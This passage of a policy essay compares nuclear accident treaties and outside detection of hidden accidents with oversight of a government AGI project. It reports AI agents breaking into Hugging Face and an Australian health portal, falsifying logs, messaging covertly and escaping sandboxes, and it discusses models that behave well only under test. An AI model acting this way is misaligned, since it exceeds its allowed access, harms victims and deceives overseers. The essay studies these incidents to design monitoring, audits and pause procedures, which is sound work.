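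The court would also need a way to stop the government from bypassing it. The 1978 law was supposed to be the only route for wiretaps of this kind, but President Bush went around it and the phone companies cooperated. In 2008 Congress protected those companies from lawsuits. An AGI statute should make it a crime for a contractor or cloud company to supply computing power for a training run that the court has not approved. Company lawyers would then have a reason to ask for the court's order.

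Congress should brief every member of the committees responsible for the project, along with cleared technical staff, before a major run begins. Two of the best-known leaks about NSA surveillance came from a Justice Department lawyer and an NSA contractor, not from legislators, which weakens the objection security officials would raise that such briefings invite leaks. Members would need test results and accident reports, but not the weights or the training methods.

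The project's legal authority should also expire every year or two, so that officials have to explain themselves to keep it. The approaching expiry of Section 215 helped force the vote on reform in 2015. Section 702 had lapsed by mid-June 2026, partly because members of both parties worried about privacy and partly because of a dispute over the next Director of National Intelligence, according to *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702 Surveillance* (Tuccille, 2026). An unrelated dispute could interrupt an AGI project in the same way, so the law should specify in advance what happens after a lapse. For example, it could let the project keep guarding its weights and monitoring its models but bar new training runs.

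## The nuclear treaties made after Chernobyl

Congress, the courts and inspectors general oversee a secret project on behalf of one country's people, but an accident can also harm people in other countries, who have no say over it. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbors about Chernobyl, and Sweden learned of the accident from its own radiation alarms. Five months later governments adopted a treaty that requires them to warn each other of such accidents, and in 1994 they adopted a second, under which they review each other's nuclear safety. The two treaties show which safety duties governments will accept toward one another, and how far those duties apply to secret programs.

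### The duty to warn

The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents in January 1985, but they were voluntary and made no difference at Chernobyl. In the summer of 1986, government experts drafted a treaty in about four weeks. IAEA member states adopted it as the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) at a special session on September 24–26, and it took effect on October 27.

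The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a warning only if an accident meets several conditions. The accident must involve a listed type of facility or activity, and radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for radiation safety in another country. The treaty sets no radiation threshold, so in practice the government that had the accident decides whether a release is serious enough to report.

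That government must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected. It can notify those states directly or through the agency, which then informs everyone else. The government must also promptly send whatever it knows about the time, place and cause of the accident, the composition and height of the release, the weather, its own radiation measurements, and the steps it is taking to protect people. Every member must name a contact point that is available around the clock.

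The treaty has no inspectors and no penalties. Members can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, but they can also opt out of this procedure, as Uzbekistan did when it joined in 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*). A government that stays silent therefore risks little under the treaty itself. No government has given notice of the radioactive ruthenium that spread across Europe in 2017.

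A government can also give notice of an accident but misreport its cause. The session that adopted the treaty had just received INSAG's first report on Chernobyl, and the IAEA's published summary praised the Soviet experts' "frank and open presentation". The delegates did not know that the Soviet delegation had left the defect in the control rods out of its account.

### Why weapons stayed outside

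The list of facilities covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on its face includes reactors on warships and reactors that make plutonium for bombs. It also covers fuel plants, waste stores and radioactive power sources in satellites. It does not mention nuclear weapons. Under a separate article, governments "may" report other nuclear accidents but do not have to. The five nuclear powers of the time (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) each declared that they would voluntarily report accidents with their weapons.

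An early case came within days, on October 3, 1986, when a missile tube exploded on the K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic northeast of Bermuda. The Soviet government told Washington and the public the next day, and the submarine sank on October 6. This was much better than its silence about Chernobyl, but the government had strong reasons to speak up, since the American navy was watching the area and Gorbachev was about to meet President Reagan in Iceland.

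Governments accepted the duty to warn of reactor accidents partly because Chernobyl's fallout had landed on their own farms, and any of them could be downwind of the next accident. Soviet silence had also delayed the news by only two days and badly damaged the country's credibility, and Gorbachev himself proposed an early-warning system in a televised speech on May 14. Governments also gave up little by accepting the duty, because neighbors would soon measure most of what the treaty required a government to reveal.

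The nuclear powers would have had more to lose from a duty to report weapons accidents, because a notice might disclose where a weapon was, or that a ship carried one, which the American navy had long refused to confirm or deny. They would probably have refused to sign a treaty that included this duty, and the other governments wanted their signatures quickly.

### Reviewing each other's regulators

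The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996, covers how governments prevent accidents. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each member to license and inspect its nuclear plants and to be able to suspend or revoke a license. Members must give the regulator adequate authority, skills and money, and ensure "an effective separation" between it and any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The Soviet regulator before Chernobyl would have failed most of these requirements.

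The treaty is enforced mainly through peer review. Before each review meeting, every member submits a report on how it is meeting its obligations. The other members read it and send written questions, which the government answers when it presents the report in Vienna (IAEA, 2024). The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive" convention, meaning that governments are supposed to improve their plants because they will have to explain themselves to other members' experts. If two members disagree about what the treaty requires, they consult at a meeting.

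Members publish a summary of each meeting, but all of them must agree on its wording, and the debates are confidential. Confidentiality may make officials more candid with one another, but a country's citizens may never learn what foreign experts criticized. A member can also withhold anything its own law protects, including national security information.

The treaty covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants. It leaves out research reactors, fuel factories, warships and weapons plants, and even the floating power station that Russia runs in the Arctic. If it applied to the American weapons complex, the United States would probably violate it, because the energy secretary both runs and regulates the complex.

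### What the reviews achieved

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan nevertheless maintained that it met the convention's requirement to separate regulation from promotion. In 2007 Japan invited a team of foreign regulators to examine the agency, in a review that the IAEA organized outside the convention. The team concluded that the agency was effectively independent of the ministry's energy office, and suggested that the law could make this clearer in future.

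In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The following year a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. Japan replaced the agency with a new regulator in September 2012. The foreign experts had looked at the right problem, but they seem to have relied too much on the agency's description of its own work. Finding out whether inspectors give way when the company objects would take a visiting team far longer than reading an organization chart.

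After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to make the convention stricter. Governments would have to ensure that new plants could prevent accidents and, if one happened, avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land. They would also have to use this goal to decide how to upgrade old plants. In 2014 the members voted to send the proposal to a special conference, but the United States and Russia opposed it. An amendment needed ratification by three quarters of the members to take effect, and would have bound only the countries that ratified it. On February 9, 2015 the conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but is not legally binding. Every member accepted it, even those that had opposed the amendment. The European Union had already written a similar goal into binding law for its own members in 2014.

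The convention has also been hard to apply to the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, which Russian troops seized in March 2022. It assigns responsibility for a plant to the country with jurisdiction over it. Ukraine's regulator claims jurisdiction but cannot send inspectors in, while Russia's state nuclear company claims to run the plant. The convention's only procedure for such a case is discussion at a meeting. The IAEA has kept its own experts at the site since September 2022, under its general authority and not the convention, but the Russian managers have at times delayed or refused them access to reactor halls, turbine halls and roofs. In August 2022 Russia blocked the final document of a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it objected to the draft's passages about the plant.

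The convention allows no more than three years between review meetings, but the pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting, and the members did not meet for a full review until March 2023, six years after the previous one. The United States, a member, may face awkward questions at future meetings because the White House now reviews the nuclear regulator's draft rules while the administration promotes new reactors. Other governments can ask how this fits the duty to separate regulation from promotion, but they cannot force a change.

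### The US–China channel for AI incidents

No treaty obliges governments to warn each other about AI accidents. The closest thing is a channel between the United States and China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, and kept it separate from the dispute over chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). China's state news agency confirmed both (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

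The governments were reacting to real accidents. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports both cases and quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who expects unauthorized access by an agent to be a likely trigger for an alert. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, worries that if such an agent got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

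Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That promise would be useful, but it doesn't concern accident reporting, and it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Officials were left to work out the details of the channel. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gives November 27 as the date of their next round of talks.

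Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The table compares the channel at that point with the 1986 treaty.

| | 1986 nuclear treaty | US–China AI channel, mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety there | A serious "incident", with no public definition |
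| Deadline | "Forthwith" | "Prompt" warnings |
| Recipient | The IAEA and any state that may be affected | The other government, with no office named |
| Secrets | The sender may give information in confidence | No public rule |

The channel also depends heavily on good relations. Preparations for the talks run through the trade negotiations led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the large disputes over AI chips remain open. China has left hotlines unanswered before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal for a dedicated channel, lists resilience as one of four weaknesses of the existing hotlines, along with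 speed, expertise and protocols.

### Which AI events should trigger a warning

A duty to warn should start with harm that can cross a border, as the nuclear treaty does. The clearest case is a model that acts outside its developer's control and has reached, or is likely to reach, computers in another country. An unintended cyberattack on a foreign hospital or power grid would also count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on cases like this, with serious physical or economic harm.

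That focus seems too narrow for a first warning. An escaped model might do nothing visible for weeks, and other countries would want to search for it during that time. But if every misbehaving model triggered a notice, governments would soon ignore the notices. If a model disables its monitoring inside a sealed laboratory, the project should therefore tell domestic overseers such as the inspector general, and notify other countries only if the model gets out. Stolen weights are harder to classify. Governments would want to know if criminals had taken a dangerous model, but the United States would be unlikely to notify China of a theft if it suspected Chinese spies.

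Someone other than the project's director should decide whether an event qualifies. The 1986 treaty leaves the decision to the government that had the accident, and a government that owns the AGI project would be judging its own mistake. Congress could give the decision to the body that investigates accidents, which would already have access to the logs. Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and the Super Intelligence Force may lack the power to impose them. Nationalization would at least remove the step of a company reporting to the government, because the government would run the laboratory, but it would also remove a company that might have spoken up.

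### How fast, and to whom

A duty to notify "forthwith" was tolerable for an accident like Chernobyl because wind takes days to carry fallout across a continent, and governments can still tell people to avoid fresh milk when the warning arrives late. A model can copy itself to another country in minutes. A workable rule might require a short first notice within an hour and a fuller one within a day. The hour should start when the project's staff or monitoring systems first detect the escape. If it started only when senior officials agreed that an escape had happened, managers could delay the notice by calling another meeting. The first notice would sometimes be wrong, so governments would need a routine way to withdraw it without treating the mistake as a scandal.

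The warning should go to every country that may be affected. If a model from a secret American project copied itself onto servers in Brazil and Germany, the channel with China would not help either country, and it would not have helped Australia. Under the nuclear treaty, the IAEA passes warnings on, but AI has no such agency. Until one exists, the project could notify each country's cyberattack response team, which would likely understand a technical warning sooner than a finance ministry and could act on it without waiting for a head of state. If the incident involved nuclear command systems, however, leaders should hear at once, as Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA.

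### What may stay secret

The 1986 treaty requires countries to report details of the release but little about the reactor's design. An AI notice could follow the same approach. Foreign defenders would need to know which addresses the model is using, which passwords and software flaws it has exploited, how to recognize its activity, and what stops it. They would not need to know its weights, its training methods, or what the government intended to use it for.

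Even this much information could help a rival. A list of the flaws a model exploited would reveal how capable the model is, and American spies might be using the same flaws. A notice could reveal that the project exists, which is one more reason to make its existence public from the start. It could also encourage the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict, by showing a rival that the project is advanced and that its security has failed. A government could also falsely report a deliberate attack as an accident. The technical details would help the recipient check such a claim, because it could use them to remove the model and see whether the attack stopped.

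Officials should be able to mark parts of a notice as confidential, but not to withhold information that a defender needs to stop the model.

Military projects are the hardest to cover. If governments copied the 1986 approach to weapons, they would probably exempt military AI and report on it only when they chose to. A nationalized AGI project might well count as military. The rule on reactors is a better precedent because it covers any reactor "wherever located", whether it belongs to a navy or a power company. An AI rule could likewise cover any model above a certain capability level, regardless of its owner or purpose.

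China and the United States are unlikely to agree to this soon. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the summit in Shenzhen, according to VOA, and Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Without a treaty, Congress could still write the duty into the law that creates an American project, requiring officials to warn any country that an escaped model may reach, even if that country has promised nothing in return. Security officials would dislike warning a rival that might not do the same, but the United States would have good reason to want the model found, because it would be running on the rival's computers, possibly next to systems that control that country's weapons.

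## Detecting a concealed accident from outside, from Chernobyl to AI

A duty to warn other countries works only if the government that had the accident complies, but outsiders can sometimes detect an accident themselves, as Sweden did with Chernobyl in April 1986. How much they can learn depends on what the accident releases, and a failed AI system releases much less than a burning reactor.

### Three days in April 1986

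The reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday, April 26, when it was still Friday evening in Sweden. Children went to school that morning in Pripyat, the town three kilometers away where the plant's workers lived. Buses began evacuating residents at about 2 p.m. on Sunday, some 36 hours after the explosion. Officials told the nearly 50,000 people who left to expect to be gone for about three days, while the rest of the country heard nothing about the accident.

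Meanwhile the wind carried the cloud northwest, and on Sunday rain fell on parts of Sweden. Just before 7 a.m. on Monday, the first employee to arrive at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, set off the radiation monitor at the entrance. So did everyone who came after, according to Kyiv Post, because they all had radioactivity on their shoes.

The managers assumed at first that Forsmark was leaking. According to an hour-by-hour account from Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, staff had checked all three reactors by 10 a.m. and found them clean. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, gives the same account and explains that the times are in Chernobyl time, so it was 8 a.m. in Sweden. Managers shut the gates, moved into a command room inside the mountain, and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometers away. Accounts differ by an hour or so on the timing. Later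 that morning, news came that Finland had high readings too. Forsmark's radiology supervisor, Lars Wahlström, telephoned Studsvik, another Swedish nuclear site, and learned that its managers were also in a crisis meeting.

Swedish defense scientists worked out where the radioactivity came from. Their early measurements showed that it came from a failed reactor rather than a bomb exploded in the atmosphere, according to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*. Sweden's weather service already calculated every day where the air over the country had come from, and that morning the path led back toward Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. The Swedes first suspected the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which was much closer than Chernobyl and had the same type of reactor.

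Diplomats pressed Moscow for information, and the Politburo met. At 9 p.m. Moscow time, a newsreader on the evening television news read a few sentences about an accident at Chernobyl, 68 hours after the explosion and 12 hours after the first alarm at Forsmark. The government might have said something within days even without the Swedish alarm, but it had not done so while evacuating a whole town.

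### What the Soviet government still withheld

According to the statement, an accident had damaged one reactor, and the government had set up a commission. It did not give the accident's date, mention radiation outside the plant, or tell anyone what to do. Some Soviet citizens learned about the Scandinavian readings from RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, which also gave safety instructions. In Kyiv, about 100 kilometers south of the plant, the May Day parade went ahead. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Chernobyl Timeline*, Gorbachev first spoke to the country about the accident on May 14, when he claimed that residents had left within hours and accused the West of exaggerating. In June the health ministry ordered its staff to classify information about the treatment of victims and the radiation doses of cleanup workers.

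Detailed maps of the fallout, which the public did not see until 1989, showed heavy contamination in parts of Belarus more than 200 kilometers from the reactor. A farmer in eastern Belarus might have had to wait three years to learn that her pasture was contaminated. Sweden flew survey planes at an altitude of 150 meters in the first days and published advice to farmers, so a dairy farmer near Gävle, the worst-hit area in Sweden, could find out in May 1986 whether to keep her cows indoors.

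Foreign measurements showed that a reactor had failed and roughly where it was, but they could not show that the control rods had helped cause the explosion or how much iodine was in the milk of a particular Soviet village.

### Why radioactivity gives itself away

Wind carries radioactive particles across borders. A becquerel is one atomic decay per second, and a good monitoring station can detect less than a millionth of a becquerel per cubic meter of air because it pumps a large volume of air through a filter. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a laboratory can identify which isotopes are on the filter.

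The mixture of isotopes points to the source and age of the material, even if officials classify what happened. Caesium-134, for example, builds up over months in a reactor's fuel, but a bomb produces hardly any. Isotopes also decay at known rates, so the ratio between a short-lived one and a long-lived one shows how long ago the material left a reactor.

But detecting an accident from outside depends on someone having the instruments. Sweden built about 25 stations at the end of the 1950s to track fallout from nuclear weapons tests, and its defense scientists ran a separate network of air filters. Nothing similar lay in the path of the anthrax cloud from Sverdlovsk, so Meselson's team had to reconstruct that path from addresses and gravestones thirteen years later.

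### Ruthenium over Europe in 2017

In early October 2017, monitoring stations in most European countries picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. The amounts were harmless, and no government reported an accident.

In 2019 Olivier Masson of France's radiation protection institute and about seventy colleagues published a study of more than 1,300 measurements. The highest reading was several hundred thousand times the lowest. The readings were hard to compare because the stations had changed their filters on different schedules, and a filter that stays in place for a week averages a one-day cloud over seven days. The researchers therefore estimated how long the cloud had probably spent over each station and recalculated the concentrations. The corrected figures, together with the weather data, pointed to the southern Urals.

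A second French team ran weather models backward from the measurements to find the place, date and size of release that best reproduced them. The best match was a release of about 250 trillion becquerels from the Mayak nuclear complex on September 26. That is a few tenths of a percent of the ruthenium-106 that escaped from Chernobyl, but still a serious accident.

The chemistry also pointed to Mayak. A damaged reactor would have released many isotopes, but the European filters held almost nothing except ruthenium, which suggested a plant that separates the components of used fuel, as Mayak does. A trace of ruthenium-103, which decays much faster, showed that the fuel was only about two years old, unusually fresh for reprocessing. Masson's team noted that physicists in Italy had ordered a strong radioactive source for a neutrino experiment, which would have required fresh fuel. Mayak was the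 supplier but never delivered the source.

Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied an accident and suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite burning up in the atmosphere. The IAEA knew of no satellite carrying ruthenium that had come down. Russia's own weather service had reported ruthenium near Mayak at 986 times the previous month's level. The evidence against Mayak is strong but circumstantial. Nobody independent has inspected the plant, and Russia has never acknowledged an accident there. Outsiders could work out the probable day of the release and the quantity released, but not whether any workers were hurt.

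### Silent stations in 2019

On August 8, 2019, something exploded at a Russian navy test range near Nyonoksa, a village on the White Sea. The defense ministry said a liquid-fuel rocket engine had blown up and that radiation was normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation on its website and then deleted the notice. Two days later Rosatom admitted that five of its employees had died. American officials later concluded that a nuclear reaction had taken place while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered missile from the sea.

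An international organization in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations that watch for nuclear tests, several of them in Russia. The network had recorded the blast. On August 10, two of the Russian stations that measure radioactive particles, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data, and two more stopped on August 13. The operators reported technical problems. A deputy foreign minister said that Russia sent the data voluntarily anyway.

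A government can evidently switch off detectors on its own territory, though Moscow could not switch off Sweden's in 1986. But four stations failing within days of an explosion looked so suspicious that it made news around the world. At the end of August the Russian weather service published a list of the isotopes it had found near the site. Several had short half-lives and pointed to a working reactor, which the official account had not mentioned.

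The people closest to the accident were worse off than the foreign analysts. Doctors in Arkhangelsk treated the injured without knowing that some were contaminated, and one doctor later turned out to have radioactive caesium in his body.

### What a failed AI system emits

A nationalized AGI project would be easy to notice while officials were building it. Satellites can photograph data centers under construction, and infrared cameras can pick up the heat from their cooling equipment. Utilities have to plan years ahead for the power, and chip suppliers know roughly what they have shipped. A rival government could probably use this evidence to estimate the project's computing power.

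None of this would show whether the models were behaving as intended. If a model learned to give harmless answers whenever it recognized a test, the data center would draw the same power as before and the test report would look reassuring. If someone stole model weights, nothing would be missing, because the thief would take a copy. If researchers gave an unreliable model control of their own computers, it would look like any other work from outside. If managers halted a training run after an accident, a thermal image might show the drop in heat, but a routine repair would also cause a drop.

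Outsiders can detect an AI accident mostly when a model accesses someone else's computer. Even then, the accident leaves no signature as reliable as isotopes. An agent can use the same methods as a human hacker, attack through a third company's machines, and alter the records. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents did all of this. They worked partly from a computer that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud company, and rehearsed ways to falsify the logs of their own actions.

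### Who noticed the accidents of 2026

| | Hugging Face | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Anthropic's three breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Main attack July 11–13 | June 19 | From April |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, by July 13 | OpenAI, by August 12 | Anthropic, on July 24 |
| Developer tells the victim | By July 21 | September 10 | July 27 |
| Public disclosure | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | September 24 | July 30 |

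Among the organizations attacked in these cases, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed an intrusion while it was happening. It locked the agents out on July 13 and announced the attack three days later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19 an alarm went off inside OpenAI because agents were misusing login credentials there, and the next day the company connected those agents to the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke certain credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

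OpenAI had seen earlier signs. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the agents overloaded and crashed an internal server that supplied them with software. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not know what the team had seen in May, so they rebuilt the server and let the evaluations resume. Within days the agents had set up a new message board and were back on the internet. This happened in an ordinary company, and it could happen more easily in a project that forbids teams in different compartments to share information.

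The Medicare case took much longer to come out. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one government institute and broke into the Medicare statistics portal instead. Australian officials did not notice. OpenAI found the breach in a review of past model behavior that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The company had a record of the breach by August 12 but did not report it until September 10. It told ITPro, for *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, that it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

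The report went by email to a public mailbox for security tips, where nobody read it for a day and a half. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, reports that technicians confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19, and the public on September 24. In the meantime, the agency's head of cybersecurity told a minister's staff that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". The breach was minor, since the agent saw statistics and file names but apparently no patient records. Still, an elected government with a free press took two weeks after receiving the email to tell the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister,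 Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why the government had not detected the intrusion itself.

Anthropic discovered its accidents because OpenAI had admitted one. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its old cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three intrusions into real organizations, the earliest in April. Only six of the 141,006 test runs it searched were involved, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The State of AI reports that two of the three organizations had not noticed anything. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* explains that Claude had mistaken live systems for part of the exercise.

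The sequence began with a victim able to notice an attack and willing to publish it. Both companies then searched their records and found older breaches that had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. They might have found them eventually, but neither had looked before July.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI investigated its own conduct, with advice from the security company CrowdStrike, and published a 37-page report on August 26. Hugging Face had already published a more technical account that included lines of code. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents.

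OpenAI also let in three unpaid outsiders, two from METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access in unusual detail. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They questioned nine researchers. They could not run the main model behind the attack, and they had to ask for each set of data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report. The agreement excluded the agents' earlier misbehavior in training, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to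 prevent another attack.

The material was too large for the investigators to read, so they analyzed it with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught several of the model's mistakes and admitted that they could not rule out deliberate deception. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. But most of the transcripts were missing small parts, so the investigators thought they had only a little over 90 percent of that activity.

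Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent, and it produced facts that OpenAI might not have published on its own. But OpenAI chose the investigators, set their questions and could have refused to let them in. INSAG's experts were in a similar position when they wrote their first report on Chernobyl, since they worked quickly from what the Soviet delegation gave them. METR itself wants more for a full investigation, including, according to The Decoder, running every model involved, reconstructing the incidents from complete records and interviewing staff. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

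Australia's position was better in one respect, because it owned the server the agent had broken into. Its technicians could compare OpenAI's account with their own logs, as foreign analysts had compared the Soviet account of Chernobyl with the physics. The government also opened a forensic inquiry and asked a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime.

### What isolation and secrecy would remove

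Cutting an AGI project off from the internet would make it safer. Agents reached Hugging Face through a server that OpenAI had connected to the internet so that models could download software, and the attack would probably not have happened without that server. But isolation would not prevent failures inside the project. The agents set up their first message board in May, took control of the software server in June and crashed it in July. No outsider knew about this until the agents had attacked another company. In an isolated project, every failure might stay hidden from outsiders.

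Nobody outside would then have had a reason to ask questions. Hugging Face would have had nothing to report on July 16. OpenAI's internal alarm might still have gone off on July 19, because the agents were attacking the company's own systems by then, but the company would have had no victim to apologize to. Anthropic would have had no disclosure to react to, and its April intrusions might still be unread in its logs.

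Classification would remove most of the remaining evidence. If the attack had started in a government laboratory, OpenAI's report, the transcripts that the METR and Redwood researchers quoted, and Hugging Face's technical account would be secret. An Australian senator obtained her government's emails by asking for them in parliament, but Australian officials would probably have treated a warning about a secret American project as an intelligence matter. Victims would see an intrusion without knowing who was responsible. Satellites could still photograph the laboratory's cooling equipment.

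A nationalized AGI project would need detectors that its managers do not control. An outside body could place decoy computers just beyond the laboratory's barrier, where no legitimate program has reason to go. If a model contacted one, the alarm would go to the inspector general and the project at the same time. The decoys would work much like the monitor at Forsmark's entrance, but they would catch only models that got past the barrier. People would have to read the logs to detect failures that stay inside.

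Congress could therefore require outside auditors with clearances to search the project's old logs every month for escapes and tampering, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The auditors would need an AI model, preferably from a different developer, to do most of the reading. The searches should be manageable, since Anthropic found its three breaches within two days of starting to look. The project could publish the number of incidents the auditors found without describing how any of them worked, so that the public would at least notice if the number rose or the reports stopped.

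## A published design for a government AGI project, tested on the Soviet failures

Auditors who find an escape in a project's logs need to be able to report it to someone with the authority to act. One of the most detailed plans for this is a 2025 report by Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development, but examines how a government that did so could reduce the danger.

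### The seven features

Her seven safety features are rules for sending warnings upward, procedures for pausing, an expert board, audit and risk-monitoring teams, a division that studies rival countries, research into verifying treaties, and a plan for using AI systems as researchers.

Technical staff would report on a model's dangerous abilities at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and whenever the model showed an ability on a prepared list. They would also report each time effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a set factor. AI companies used factors between two and six in their policies when she wrote. A report would be due well before a model became dangerous enough to require a pause, so that leaders had time to think. For emergencies she would copy CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the President. In its first year,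 CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could stop a training run if they feared an imminent disaster. The employee would ask a designated colleague to stop it. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the employee would have to justify the pause to the audit and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat seemed credible, the Board and a senior official in the executive branch would hear of it within several more hours, and the Board would decide whether to resume. The President could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the staff's power to stop a run to the system in Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord that stops it.

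Even if nobody raised an alarm, the project would stop at four checkpoints for each model:

1. Before the main training run begins.
2. After that run, before the further training that refines the model's skills and adds safety features.
3. Before staff use the model for work inside the project.
4. Before they give it access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the next step is safe enough, and a supermajority of the Board would have to accept it. The Board would set limits on risk comparable to those for nuclear reactors, whose designers American regulators expect to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's, partly because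 a model may recognize a test and behave well only during it. She concludes that pauses are likely and that her rules would delay AGI until the science improves.

The Board would consist of civilians who understand the catastrophic risks of AI. Its members could be appointed the way the nuclear safety board's are, but an act of Congress would give it binding votes on large new training runs and on how the project uses a trained model internally. A simple majority could approve decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a new testing method, while resuming training after a pause would require a supermajority. Qualified members might be hard to find, because AI expertise does not guarantee knowledge of these risks. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic AI safety concepts.

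Two teams would work below the Board. The audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the project's safety methods could fail. The risk-monitoring team would estimate, at every checkpoint, the probability of each kind of catastrophe if the project went ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse wants this team's members to have no other job because she expects competition with other countries to distort the estimates. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned federal agencies not to confuse estimating a risk with deciding what to do about it, but it did not recommend separate staff for each.

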